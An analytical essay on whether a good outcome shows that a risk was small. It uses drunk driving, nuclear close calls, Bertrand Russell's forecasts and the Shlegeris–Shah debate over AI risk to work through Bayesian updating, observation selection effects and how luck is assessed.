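# Does "it turned out fine" show that a risk was small? Good outcomes, luck and the assessment of catastrophic risk

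## The argument and the terms it needs

An argument from a good outcome starts from the fact that something went well and concludes that it was never very dangerous. People make this argument about surgery, mountaineering, spaceflight and nuclear weapons. Critics usually reply that everyone involved got lucky and that the same plans could have ended in disaster. The dispute belongs partly to epistemology, the study of what evidence justifies people in believing, and partly to risk assessment, where engineers and governments have to quantify harms that may never have happened.

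A small case contains most of the difficulty. A man drinks heavily at a party, drives home and arrives without a scratch. The next morning a friend tells him that he could have killed somebody. He answers that he got home fine, so it can't have been that dangerous. In steps, his argument runs:

1. The friend says that the drive was dangerous.
2. Nothing bad happened on the drive.
3. So the danger was small.

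The conclusion does not follow with certainty, because dangerous activities usually end well. The CDC, the US public health agency, estimated from survey answers that American adults drove after drinking too much about 125 million times in 2020. *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, reports that 11,727 people died in 2020 in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver. That is roughly one death per 10,000 drives. The figure is crude, because the survey relied on people's own sense of having had "perhaps too much to drink", while NHTSA counts drivers above a set blood alcohol level. Nearly every drunk driver could therefore make the man's argument the next morning, including those who will later kill someone. The argument can still supply some evidence, but it is hard to say how much.

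The same argument appears at a much larger scale. In his 2020 essay *How good is humanity at coordination?*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described two camps within the effective altruism movement. One camp, which he leaned towards, sees a string of near misses and reckless choices in the history of nuclear weapons. The other observes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon, or set one off by accident, since 1945, and takes this as evidence that humanity handles dangerous technology well. Shlegeris wrote that the split mostly came up because of AI risk. People in the optimistic camp tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%, and people in his own camp at 40–80%.

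### Three questions in one phrase

Someone who says "it turned out fine" may be answering whether the man decided well, how high the risk was that night, or how high it will be the next time he drives drunk. These questions can easily have different answers.

Whether he decided well depends on what he knew and what he stood to gain or lose. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, argue that information that arrives only after a decision has no bearing on the decision's quality. They quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who treats a decision as a bet to be judged by "the stakes and the odds". If the man had drunk the same amount and driven the same road to get a bleeding friend to hospital, with no ambulance in reach, his risk of crashing would have been the same, but what he stood to gain might have made the decision a good one. Baron and Hershey accept that a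 judge who does not know what the decision maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a clue that the odds looked bad beforehand. They use "outcome bias" for the error of a judge who already knows everything the decision maker knew and still lets the result affect the verdict.

The risk that night depended on the drink, the road and the traffic. The man's argument is meant to settle how high that risk was, and nothing he does afterwards can change it.

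The risk next time may differ, since he may drink more or the road may be icy. How much people can learn about one trip from another depends on what the two have in common and how much of that they already know. Baron and Hershey illustrate this with a deck of cards. Someone who doesn't know the share of red cards in the deck learns about it by drawing, but someone who knows the deck is ordinary, and puts each card back, learns nothing from any number of draws. A reader commenting on *How good is humanity at coordination?* makes a related point about poker. A player who won last week may have had good cards, whereas calling the player *good at poker* means claiming that some underlying fact produced the win and will probably produce more.

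Blame is a separate question from risk, though people tend to mix the two. Philosophers have long used a pair of drunk drivers to raise the question of blame. *The Folk Concept of Luck* (Attie-Picker, 2019) describes the two as behaving identically, but one gets home without harming anyone and the other hits a passer-by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls luck in how things turn out "resultant luck" and sets out the puzzle it creates. Most people think that nobody should be blamed for what lies outside their control, yet most people blame the second driver more. We can say that the two drivers ran the same risk, if they really did behave alike in similar conditions, without solving this puzzle.

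### Prior risk, reruns and luck

The *prior risk* is the probability of the bad outcome, given the conditions just before the event. It is a fact about the situation, as the share of red cards is a fact about a deck, and people may be unsure of it. We can picture this by rerunning the night many times with the same driver, car and road, and the same amount drunk. The reruns differ in when the lights change, whether a cyclist comes round the bend, and whether the driver's eyes close for half a second or for two. If he crashes in 5 reruns out of 100, the prior risk was about 5%.

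Programmers can do this literally, because a simulation takes its chance events from a *random seed*, a single number that fixes every random draw. *Generating universes within universes with a single seed* (2026), a tutorial on statistical programming, gives a toy example in which each new number is the last one multiplied by 5, plus 3, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 8. A seed of 1 yields 0, 3, 2, 5, and a seed of 1234 yields 5, 4, 7, 6. The numbers look haphazard, but the same seed always gives the same sequence, and a new seed gives different luck under the same rules. By analogy, the random seed of the man's drive is the whole set of accidents of timing, weather and mood that went with it. He drew one seed, and the prior risk is the share of all the seeds he might have drawn that lead to a crash.

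An outcome is *robust to chance* if it would have come about in nearly all reruns of the same situation with different luck. A sober driver's safe arrival on a quiet road is robust to chance. The drunk man's safe arrival is fairly robust if his prior risk was 5%, but not if it was 50%. The same question applies to historical events. *How fragile was history*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether small changes in earlier conditions would have had huge consequences, as in chaos theory, and gives the example of Hitler dying in the First World War or being assassinated in 1944.

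When things have gone well, "they were lucky" and "the prior risk was high" mean nearly the same thing. A critic who says "luck" therefore needs evidence besides the outcome, and so does someone who says luck had nothing to do with it. Without that evidence, each is only restating their side of the disagreement.

According to Attie-Picker, philosophers tie luck to lack of control, low probability and "modal fragility", meaning that the outcome would not have occurred if circumstances had differed slightly. His experiments suggest that ordinary speakers' use of the word also depends on their opinion of the conduct. In one experiment, participants read about a university president who let a controversial speaker give a talk, with good results. Participants attributed the results to luck if they disagreed with the decision, but not if they thought it was right. "We were lucky" can thus express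 disapproval of what people did as well as an estimate of the odds, which is a reason to prefer the narrower phrase.

A *near miss* is an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster and did not. This definition follows *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), which requires a "nontrivial expectation" of disaster that fails to come true by chance. If the man drifts across the centre line and an oncoming van swerves in time, everybody will recognise a near miss. But a quiet drive home on which he noticed nothing was also a near miss if his prior risk was 50%.

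### One update, worked through

Probability theory gives a rule for how far a safe arrival should move a belief about the risk. A *prior* is a belief, expressed in probabilities, before someone takes the evidence into account, and a *posterior* is the belief afterwards. (The prior is a state of mind, and the prior risk a feature of the drive, although the names are confusingly close.) The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence: it is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, connects them:

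$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose that the friend is torn between two hypotheses. Either the drive carried a 50% risk of a crash, or it carried a 5% risk, and before hearing how it went she finds these equally likely. Her prior odds are 1 to 1. Then she learns that he got home. A safe trip had a probability of 0.95 if the risk was 5%, and of 0.50 if the risk was 50%, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower risk is

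$$\frac{0.95}{0.50} = 1.9$$

Her posterior odds are 1.9 to 1. The probability she gives to the lower risk is therefore 1.9 divided by 2.9, or about 66%, up from 50%.

The man's safe arrival is therefore evidence for his side, but it is weaker than he supposes, because his friend should still give about a 34% chance to the hypothesis that he had a 50% chance of crashing. If she averages the two hypotheses, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is, her overall estimate of the risk falls from 27.5% to about 20.5%. The prior risk itself has not changed, because whichever figure was correct was already correct when he started the car.

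The 50% and 5% are made up to keep the arithmetic simple, and both are far above the real danger of a single drunk drive. With realistic numbers, one safe trip is almost no evidence that the risk is small. NHTSA's *Drunk Driving* puts the risk of a crash at about 4 times a sober driver's at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 grams per decilitre, and at 12 times or more at 0.15. If one hypothesis puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 per drive and another puts it at four times that, a safe arrival has a likelihood ratio of 0.9999/0.9996, or about 1.0003, in favour of the lower risk. Someone who was 50% confident in the lower risk would then be about 50.01% confident. How much a good outcome can show depends heavily on which hypotheses are being compared.

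### Why catastrophes make this hard

Researchers can study the risk of drunk driving using millions of trips rather than one. Some of those trips end in crashes, and the researchers survive to compare the crash rates of drunk and sober drivers. Even with the invented numbers, repeated trips quickly provide strong evidence. If the man made ten such drives at the same unknown risk, with independent outcomes, and got home every time, the likelihood ratio would be 1.9 to the tenth power, or about 610. The friend would have to concede that the 50% hypothesis was almost certainly false.

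Catastrophes offer very few repeated trials. There have been only a handful of serious nuclear crises since 1945, and nobody can rerun them to see how often they would end in war. Later decades do not repeat the conditions of earlier ones either, because leaders, arsenals and warning systems have all changed. A bad enough outcome may also leave nobody to learn from it, so anyone able to consult the record will find no such outcome there. This is an *observation selection effect*, a distortion that arises because some outcomes would have left nobody to observe them.

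People have drawn three different lessons from the same clean record. The first is that the absence of disaster should lower everyone's estimate of the risk, because a likely disaster would probably have happened by now. The second is that a lucky outcome is weak evidence, and that how people behaved and how close they came to disaster are better evidence of the prior risk. The third is that survivors cannot learn about the risk from their own survival, because nobody could have observed the alternative, whatever the risk was.

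## The view that a good outcome is evidence of low risk

The optimists start from what people could have predicted. Part of Shlegeris's *How good is humanity at coordination?* is a dialogue between "Me" and "Them", a composite of people he had argued with. When he brings up stories of extreme recklessness with nuclear weapons, the optimist asks him to imagine the two of them betting in 1945, just after the war, on how many nuclear weapons anyone would fire in anger over the next fifty years, how many people the weapons would kill and how many buildings they would destroy. The answer to each was zero, leaving aside harm from weapons tests. Shlegeris admits he would have lost money.

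Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, commented that he mostly endorsed the optimist's lines as a statement of his own views, which suggests they aren't a caricature even though an opponent wrote them. He also supplied a step in the argument that Shlegeris had said he didn't know how to put into words.

Bets are useful because both sides agree the terms in advance, so the loser can't decide afterwards that some other fact was the important one. These bets are imaginary, though, and the optimist picks the questions already knowing the answers. Shlegeris replied that he would have won plenty of other bets, on whether people would behave recklessly. Another commenter, David Manheim, thought that record was more mixed than Shlegeris supposed. He pointed to the arms control treaties, the international inspections, and the countries that renounced nuclear weapons, including South Africa and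 Libya. Someone who bet every year against any new step of this kind would have won in many years but not all. Manheim also conceded that it is hard to judge fairly, in hindsight, what odds anyone would have accepted.

### Why the optimists distrust close-call stories

Shlegeris took his stories from *The Doomsday Machine* by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans before he became an activist. The optimist in the dialogue calls Ellsberg probably unreliable and says that he massively exaggerated the dangers of nuclear winter. This is a weak reason to dismiss him, because he could be wrong about the climate after a nuclear war and still remember correctly how the launch procedures worked.

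The optimist also has a more general complaint that doesn't depend on Ellsberg: "There will always be people telling you that something was a disaster." Crews have sat through a great many quiet shifts in missile bunkers and radar stations, and nobody writes books about them. Authors write about the few nights when an alarm went off, and they have every reason to make those nights sound as close to war as the facts allow. A reader who knows only the stories has seen a sample chosen for its drama. Shah said he knew nothing specific about Ellsberg but accepted the rule of thumb that the stories people hear are likely to be sensationalised.

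Deterrence may also have made the danger look greater than it was. Donald Hobson, also commenting on the post, observed that a nuclear power does not want to launch anything but does want its enemies to think it is on a hair trigger. Some of the recklessness that alarmed outsiders may therefore have been for show. I give this argument only limited weight, because putting on such a show with real missiles and crews carries some risk.

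Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Governments keep their accidents secret when they can, so the public list of close calls may leave out some of the worst. The optimists reasonably answer that a list distorted in both directions is a poor basis for any estimate. The count of nuclear attacks on cities doesn't have this problem, because nobody could have hidden one.

### The unknown filter

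Suppose a visitor sees a busy junction with no traffic lights and expects a serious crash every month. He then learns that there hasn't been one in thirty years. It is much more likely that he has missed something than that the town's drivers have been lucky all that time. Perhaps everyone slows down because the junction looks so dangerous.

Shah reasons in the same way about catastrophes. He wrote that the lack of really bad failures so far implies "some filter that prevents really bad failures from being likely". Shlegeris had argued that accidents in state bioweapons programmes had already killed thousands of people, and that there was no particular reason why they couldn't cause worse disasters. Shah agreed that nobody knows what the filter is, but he thought that "no particular reason" described "our map", meaning what we know, and that there probably is a reason.

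An example with invented numbers shows why the argument has force. Suppose that ten nuclear crises each had an independent one in three chance of ending in war. All ten would pass without war only about 1.7% of the time. If each had only a 1% chance, all ten would pass without war about 90% of the time. Ten peaceful outcomes are therefore about 52 times as likely under the safer hypothesis, so even someone who initially gave it a 10% chance should now give it about 85%. The optimist thinks Shlegeris is in this position, and that because things that sound as if they should have gone terribly keep going fine, he should consider that he is "just really confused about how dangerous things are".

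The strength of this argument depends on the risk estimate it is used against. By the same calculation, if each crisis carried a 5% chance of war, all ten would pass without war about 60% of the time, and the likelihood ratio in favour of the 1% hypothesis would fall to about 1.5. Repeated escapes are strong evidence against the claim that the world repeatedly faced an even chance of war. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that each crisis was moderately dangerous, and even a 5% chance of nuclear war is alarming.

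The filter might be that people do better when the stakes are high, as the optimist suggests. One commenter, Vaniver, argued that people put in effort in proportion to how much a problem matters, and leave many small problems unsolved because fixing them would take too much effort. If that is right, we can learn little from a long list of botched minor problems about how people will handle a major one. But Shlegeris saw no sign that governments had handled nuclear weapons noticeably better than problems with lower stakes.

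### Bertrand Russell's forecasts

The optimists also point out that clever people at the time expected much worse. Their main example is Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who campaigned against nuclear weapons. The optimist in the dialogue says that Russell's writings imply a very small probability for what happened, and Shlegeris concedes the point.

Russell made his most sweeping forecast in a 1950 essay, *The Future of Mankind*. As UnHerd (2021) recounts, he thought that unless something "unforeseeable" happened, the century would end with humanity extinct, thrown back into barbarism or united under a world government. He had held similar views since a few days after the bomb was first used, which is almost exactly the date of the optimist's imaginary bet. *Civilization and the Bomb, 1944–47*, a volume of his papers, includes an essay he wrote before Japan surrendered on 14 August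 1945, in which he already argued for forcing a world government into being.

Later, in February 1958, he told a rally of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament that the human race had an even chance of existing in forty years, according to an Associated Press report reprinted in International Socialist Review (1958). In a letter of 24 August 1959, he denied having said that extinction was more likely: "I said that the chances of extinction or survival were even" (quoted in the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 131490*, 2017). By early 1963 he was more pessimistic. When an interviewer for Playboy reminded him that a year had passed since his warning in Trafalgar Square and that the world was still there, Russell answered that "we have been extremely lucky so far" and that "the odds are about three to one against survival" to the end of the century.

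To judge how far survival counts against Russell, we can compare him with an imaginary contemporary who put the chance of extinction by 2000 at 5%. Against Russell's even odds of 1959, survival favours the contemporary by a likelihood ratio of 1.9, as in the drunk driver's case. Against the 75% Russell gave in 1963, the ratio is 0.95/0.25, or 3.8. Someone who found the two men equally credible in 1963 should now give the contemporary's estimate about 79% credence. This counts against Russell, but only moderately, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's 75% predictions should fail a quarter of the time.

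The forecast of 1950 did much worse. Apart from his escape clause, Russell did not allow for a divided world that kept its nuclear weapons and didn't use them. The fact that only survivors can check the forecast doesn't excuse this failure, because two of his three possibilities left survivors. If he had been right, they would now be living in the ruins or under a world government.

Still, Russell was only one man, and the optimists picked him knowing that he had been wrong. They accuse people who tell close-call stories of doing something similar. Other writers of the time did better. George Orwell, in Partisan Review's *Future of Socialism* (1947), listed as one possibility that the bomb would inspire so much fear that "everyone will refrain from using" it. He thought this the worst possibility of all, because it would divide the world among a few unconquerable slave states. In July 1950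 *The Spectator* discussed a cabled report that Russell had told a Sydney audience that a third world war was already in its initial stages. The magazine wondered whether the cable had distorted his meaning, and added that his prediction of a ten-year war was worth about as much as one from the comedian Danny Kaye. A fair test would count all the informed forecasts of those years, including the calm ones that few people remember.

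Russell also had a cause to promote. Perkins (1994) writes that, in the first years after the war, he hoped the United States would use its nuclear monopoly to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international controls. A campaigner has reasons to describe a danger vividly, and his warnings may reduce the danger if they frighten enough people. In that case, the fear that Russell helped to spread is part of the reason his forecast failed.

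The same possibility complicates other failed alarms. Time's *A State of Siege* (1968) reported a speech in which the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow predicted that before 2000 the rich countries would be "surrounded by a sea of famine" unless the world took on three enormous tasks. One was for rich countries to give perhaps 20% of their national product in aid for 15 years, which they never did. Another was to make farming in poor countries more efficient, and this happened. There were terrible famines, but none on the scale that Snow feared. An optimist can fairly say that he underrated how well people would respond, but the danger may have been real until they did.

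We also can't tell from a failed forecast whether a filter or luck was responsible. UnHerd offered ten explanations of Russell's mistake, some as jokes. The serious ones included mutual deterrence and the trouble of building an arsenal, either of which could be a filter. The last was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who recognised a false alarm in 1983, and here the article suggested that Russell "was almost right".

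The two sides would sometimes describe the same event differently. In *The Last Essay*, a 1967 manuscript, Russell wrote that in the Cuban crisis Khrushchev's nerve had failed at the last possible moment, and that this had let the world live until the next one. "Can we count on this always happening?" he asked. Russell saw this as a lucky escape, but an optimist could answer that leaders who face the destruction of their own country usually do lose their nerve, and that a filter might consist of tendencies like this. Evidence about how leaders behave in such crises would help to decide between these readings.

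### Limits that the optimists accept

Shah accepts that reckless behaviour is evidence of danger, and says he is mostly arguing about how far to update. For example, before hearing any specific arguments, he would put about 0.1% on the claim that an accident with some particular powerful technology will directly cause human extinction. For AI, the arguments and the evidence of poor human responses raise his estimate to about 10%. When people give him single examples of things going wrong, he is tempted to ask, "where do you think the 10% comes from?" In odds, he has moved from 1:999 to 1:9, a factor of 111. Moving from 0.1% to 50% takes a factor of 999, and moving to 90% takes nearly 9,000. Somebody who starts at 0.1% and ends at 90% therefore needs evidence about eighty times as strong as the evidence that took Shah to 10%.

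He acknowledged that he had not reached his own view through this calculation. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. A person who begins at 5% needs a factor of only 19 to reach 50%, so two people can agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree widely about the final risk.

Shah also applies his view mainly to accidents. He calls the Second World War, which killed about 2% of humanity, the strongest example against his side. He thinks the difference is that nearly everyone has an interest in preventing accidents, whereas some people may want a conflict. He had made a similar distinction in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), where he noted that nuclear deterrence requires each side to be able to hurt the other, while an AI catastrophe would also hurt whoever caused it.

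This concession weakens the optimists' best example. Firing a weapon at an enemy is an act of war, so the bets of 1945 were largely about conflict. Shah's argument best fits the absence of accidental detonations since then. Accidental war falls somewhere between the two, because nobody wants it but governments deliberately make the threats that could lead to it. Russell told Playboy that he feared "an unintended war triggered by an explosive situation" like the one in Cuba.

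The claim also depends on what counts as a failure. When a commenter raised the anthrax attacks of 2001, which seemed to have come from American stockpiles, Shah replied that by "very bad" he meant something like the death of a significant fraction of humanity. Elsewhere he noted that no man-made risk had ever killed 10% of people. A threshold that high rules out smaller disasters as counterexamples, but it also reduces the evidence for the claim. For most of history nobody had a technology that could kill a tenth of humanity in an accident, so most of the years without such an accident are no evidence of a filter.

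The optimists say what would change their minds. The optimist in the dialogue would become less optimistic if covid turned out to have escaped from a bioweapons laboratory. Shlegeris found this puzzling, since everyone already knew that such programmes had killed people by accident. Shah thinks the size of the failure matters, because a pandemic that began with a lapse in biosecurity would mean that the filter was much weaker than he had thought. He also checked his view against a survey of experts on what covid implied for biological risks, looking mainly at natural pandemics. The experts were a little more pessimistic than his model predicted, which he counted as some evidence against it, but he thought they were more optimistic than Shlegeris's model would have predicted.

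## The view that a lucky outcome shows little about safety

Shlegeris readily concedes the 1945 bet on nuclear use because he doubts that it was the right thing to bet on. In *How good is humanity at coordination?* he guesses that he might have given a 30% chance to the actual outcome, in which no nuclear weapon was fired, and adds that "it's not that bad to have something 30% likely happen". He would rather score a worldview on many questions about conduct, such as whether anyone would build a doomsday machine or whether countries would take a particular precaution against accidental nuclear war. The Soviet Union did build something close to a doomsday machine, the Dead Hand system, which was meant to ensure a retaliatory strike even after an attack had killed the leadership. Shlegeris suspects that the optimists would have given about a 5% chance to a number of reckless acts to which he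 would have given 30%, and he considers this a much worse mistake than his own.

### Keeping score

He puts this in terms of losing "Bayes points". In one common way of counting them, a forecaster who gave probability $p$ to what happened loses $\log_2(1/p)$ points. A forecaster who gave it 50% loses one point, one who gave it 25% loses two, and one who was certain of it loses none. The table applies this rule to two imaginary forecasters. The 30% and 5% are Shlegeris's guesses, the 90% is an invented figure for a confident optimist, and the three reckless acts are placeholders for whatever his list would contain.

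| What happened (illustrative numbers) | Pessimist's forecast | Points lost | Optimist's forecast | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapon fired in fifty years | 30% | 1.74 | 90% | 0.15 |
| Three reckless acts | 30% each | 5.21 | 5% each | 12.97 |
| Total | | 6.95 | | 13.12 |

The optimist does better on the outcome but much worse overall, and likelihood ratios give the same result. The outcome was three times as probable on the optimist's view, but each of the three reckless acts was six times as probable on the pessimist's. The whole record therefore favours the pessimist by 6 × 6 × 6 / 3, or 72 to 1.

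That figure is unreliable, partly because multiplying the sixes assumes that the acts were independent, and they probably weren't. A government that builds one reckless system is more likely to build another, since the same people and fears are behind both. If all three acts came from a single decision, the ratio falls to 6/3, or 2 to 1.

The list also leaves out the reckless things that nobody did. Suppose the two forecasters gave the same 30% and 5% to some act that never took place. The optimist gave 95% to what happened and the pessimist 70%, which favours the optimist by about 1.36. This is a small gain, but fourteen such non-events would cancel the whole 72. Shlegeris took his examples from a book about recklessness, so he was unlikely to come across many of them. Another commenter on his post, Ben Pace, described a better procedure: first work out which things could have been major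 disasters, and then look at how carefully or sloppily people handled each one. (Pace added that he had no idea how to do the maths.)

Shlegeris's 30% is also a guess made long afterwards, and when the optimist brought up Bertrand Russell, Shlegeris conceded that it might be too high. If he would have said 3% in 1945, the outcome favours the optimist by 30 to 1 and the total drops from 72 to about 7.

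Even a pessimist who correctly predicts reckless conduct has not shown that the danger was high. The optimist in the dialogue objects that the bet on the outcome was the only one "unambiguously connected to the thing we actually care about". The risk of catastrophe depends on how often people act recklessly and on how often a reckless act ends in disaster, and scoring conduct measures only the first. The commenter Vaniver explained Shlegeris's position with the example of a toddler, who doesn't know what to avoid and so comes to whatever harm the surroundings allow. Watching the toddler shows how it behaves, but somebody who wants to know how dangerous the room is has to look at the room, or at how often toddlers get hurt in it. If people were as reckless with nuclear weapons as Shlegeris believes, decades without a nuclear attack are some evidence that their reckless acts were less likely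 to end in disaster than they seemed.

Still, people's conduct is the better guide to how they will behave in other situations. Shlegeris wanted to know whether humans can be trusted with extremely dangerous technology in general, and if missiles happened to be hard to set off by mistake, that would not help much to answer the question.

### Treaties count as conduct too

One of Shlegeris's test questions was whether countries would take a given measure to make accidental war less likely. The arms control measures that David Manheim listed in reply should therefore count towards a forecaster's score. They included the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the two rounds of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the superpowers, and cuts in stockpiles. Manheim also credited International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors with keeping many countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Several former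 Soviet republics gave up theirs. A forecaster who expected wild and reckless behaviour should have found much of this surprising.

If the pessimist in the invented scoring gave each such agreement a 30% chance and the optimist gave it 70%, each one that came about favours the optimist by a factor of 7/3. Three agreements reduce the pessimist's lead from 72 to under 6, and five bring the two forecasters almost level. These numbers are no better than the earlier ones, but they show that Shlegeris can't claim to have won "almost all" of the bets on conduct without saying which bets he means.

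He could answer that signing a treaty is not the same as being careful. Even after the SALT agreements, the American and Soviet stockpile in the early 1980s was equivalent to about twenty billion tons of TNT, according to *What Luck Has to Do With It* (Kalanyos, 2025), which uses two scares in 1983 to study how experiences of luck affect leaders' nuclear decisions. Another commenter, ryan_b, thought that people are good at forming groups to solve a problem but that the groups then decay, and pointed to cheating scandals in the American nuclear force and withdrawals from arms control agreements. Events since then fit this fairly well. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, ran only until February 2026. The European Leadership Network's *Reversing the slide to nuclear war explained* pointed out in advance that its expiry would leave the two countries without such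 a bilateral treaty. I would not call the overall record reckless or careful, because governments took real precautions, often late, and let some of them lapse.

### Winning at poker and being good at poker

Vaniver brought up poker because he thought Shlegeris and his opponents were using "likely" in two senses. People may ask how probable a peaceful result was in the past, or whether humans have some trait that will make the next one peaceful too. In poker, only the player's skill helps predict next week's game, and nobody can observe skill directly.

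A single win at poker is poor evidence of skill. If an average player wins a six-person game one time in six and a strong player wins one time in four, a strong player is only 1.5 times as likely to win. Watching the hands can tell an observer much more. Suppose the winner bet all his chips at even money that the last card would be one of the four that could save him, out of 46 he hadn't seen, which gave him about a 9% chance. The card came and he won the evening, but the bet suggests that he is a weak player. Shlegeris thinks the history of nuclear weapons contains a lot of bets like this one.

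Shah agreed with nearly all of it and couldn't see where Vaniver had expected him to object. He said that any judgement of skill has to rest on past games, so the argument is about which model of the world the past supports. He thought he might put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 30%, instead of his usual 10%, if he accepted the model in which coordination is hard and the lack of accidents so far is "just luck". A large part of his disagreement with Shlegeris therefore comes from how each reads the historical record.

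A poker player can count the cards that would save him and work out his 9% chance, but nobody can calculate the odds in a nuclear crisis this way. So two people who watch the same leaders make the same choices may still disagree about how bad the bet was.

### Pelopidas on luck and control

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks that experts on nuclear crises have avoided this problem by treating luck as if it were skill. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that overconfidence that nuclear weapons can be controlled is itself dangerous, and examines how people failed to learn from past crises, above all the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Scholars often say that luck helped to end that crisis peacefully, but then draw lessons from it as though good management had done so.

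In *Schelling, la dissuasion et la chance*, a 2019 interview with Natália Frozel Barros and Alessio Motta, Pelopidas says luck is at work when people get the result they wanted because of something outside the official procedures and the dealings between the two sides. For example, someone may have disobeyed an order, or the equipment may have failed even though everyone obeyed. He also cites Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty during the 1983 false alarm only because a colleague couldn't come in. Some experts now say that Petrov simply followed protocol, which Pelopidas calls half true. Petrov did reason sensibly that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. But he also used up several of the roughly eight minutes that Soviet leaders would have had to respond, and he doubted equipment that nobody had trained him to question.

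Pelopidas finds two inconsistencies in how his field treats such cases, one of which he calls epistemic. Scholars quote participants who credited luck. Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state whom Kennedy consulted during the crisis, called the result "plain dumb luck", and General Lee Butler, who later commanded the American nuclear forces, spoke of divine providence. The scholars don't know what to do with these statements, so they end up describing the same events as the skilful handling of risk. But luck beyond anyone's control and skilful control are different explanations, with different implications for the next crisis.

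The other inconsistency is practical, and arises because most work in security studies is expected to end in advice to governments. An author who writes about a crisis therefore has to explain how leaders could manage the next one better. Admitting that luck decided the outcome means admitting that a crisis may be unmanageable, which is hard to turn into a recommendation. Pelopidas says authors respond by turning luck back into "risk", meaning something with odds that a competent leader can handle.

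Pelopidas traces some of this to Thomas Schelling, the economist whose books shaped thinking about nuclear deterrence. A threat to answer an attack with nuclear weapons is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. Pelopidas told his interviewers that he could credibly threaten to walk out if the interview went badly, but not to shoot them both with a bazooka. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". Even if a leader doesn't intend to retaliate, the enemy has to fear that the crisis might escalate to nuclear war anyway. Pelopidas objects that Schelling then reintroduced control by considering only a limited set of possibilities, treating some as likelier than others, and setting accidental escalation aside. Schelling wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war". Readers nevertheless thought he had accounted for everything that could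 go wrong.

The testimony about 1962 deserves some weight but not complete trust. Acheson had urged Kennedy to bomb the missile sites, and Kennedy chose a blockade. Attie-Picker's experiments suggest that people tend to put good results down to luck when they disagreed with the decision, and Acheson may have been doing the same. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, is a better witness for Pelopidas because he changed his mind. Kalanyos notes that McNamara had long argued against a role for luck. He accepted one after learning, thirty years later, that Soviet submarines near Cuba had carried nuclear torpedoes. He had felt more in control than he was, which is the kind of overconfidence Pelopidas has in mind.

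It is less clear that a lack of control means a high prior risk. Imagine that a swimmer who is too tired to control where he goes drifts back to the beach. If the current there always runs towards the shore, he would have come back in nearly all reruns, but if it changes direction every hour, he was in great danger. By Pelopidas's definition he was lucky in both cases. Optimists similarly argue that if Petrov had reported an attack, the Soviet leaders would have held their fire. Pelopidas replies that historians need to do more research on this, and that Petrov never gave the leaders the chance to show what they would have done. Both points seem right to me, and they leave open how high the prior risk was that night.

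Pelopidas doesn't attribute the whole peaceful record to luck. He says people should ask case by case where luck played a part. He also accepts that great powers facing defeat in ordinary wars chose not to use nuclear weapons. The possible reasons he lists include a taboo, habit, bureaucratic inertia and plain calculation, any of which could be part of the filter Shah believes in. His thesis is therefore a stronger objection to the belief of some officials that they had the crises under control than to the optimists' view that something, whatever it was, made war unlikely.

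### Can a risk without a number be high?

Pelopidas also holds that luck is a matter of uncertainty rather than risk. Economists and political scientists often use "risk" for cases where people can put probabilities on the outcomes, as with dice, and "uncertainty" for cases where they can't. Kalanyos agrees with Pelopidas and criticises Alan Phillips's earlier attempt to calculate how lucky humanity has been, arguing that luck is by nature unpredictable.

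This creates a difficulty for the people who make the argument. Kalanyos opens his article by saying that luck is the reason human history did not end decades ago. In *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us*, an OUPblog summary of their 2024 article on nuclear risk reduction, Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland call nuclear risks "effectively unmeasurable", but also say that leading advocates of risk reduction "systematically underestimated the chances of disaster". Nobody can say that an estimate was too low without knowing something about the true value.

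The claim is defensible if "unmeasurable" means that nobody can give a precise figure. People can know that one suitcase is heavier than another without owning a scale. Pelopidas and Egeland make such comparisons when they accept that electronic locks on warheads, crisis hotlines and changes of doctrine may reduce risk "in an objective sense". A range would also be enough to identify an underestimate. If the evidence supports only "somewhere between 1% and 40%" for a particular crisis, an adviser who said 0.1% underestimated the danger. But an adviser who said 3% may have been right, and the evidence would not justify saying that the world probably came close to war.

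The argument from uncertainty therefore supports the conclusion that confidence in a low risk was unjustified, but it doesn't support confidence in a high one. That is enough for some decisions. An engineer who can't rule out that a bridge will collapse should close it, even if she can't give the odds. But the argument doesn't settle Shlegeris's disagreement with Shah, because both already think the danger from AI is far too high to ignore, and they disagree about how high it is.

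Shlegeris would probably reject the ban on numbers, since his scoring depends on them. The prior risk of a crisis may be impossible to measure, but people can still have beliefs about it, and a probability can describe those beliefs. The drunk driver's friend had no data about his reflexes when she gave even odds to her two hypotheses. Pelopidas can reply with the good example of McNamara, who could not have put a probability on torpedoes he had never heard of. But McNamara could have set aside some probability for dangers he didn't know about, and advisers who feel in control of a crisis probably set aside too little.

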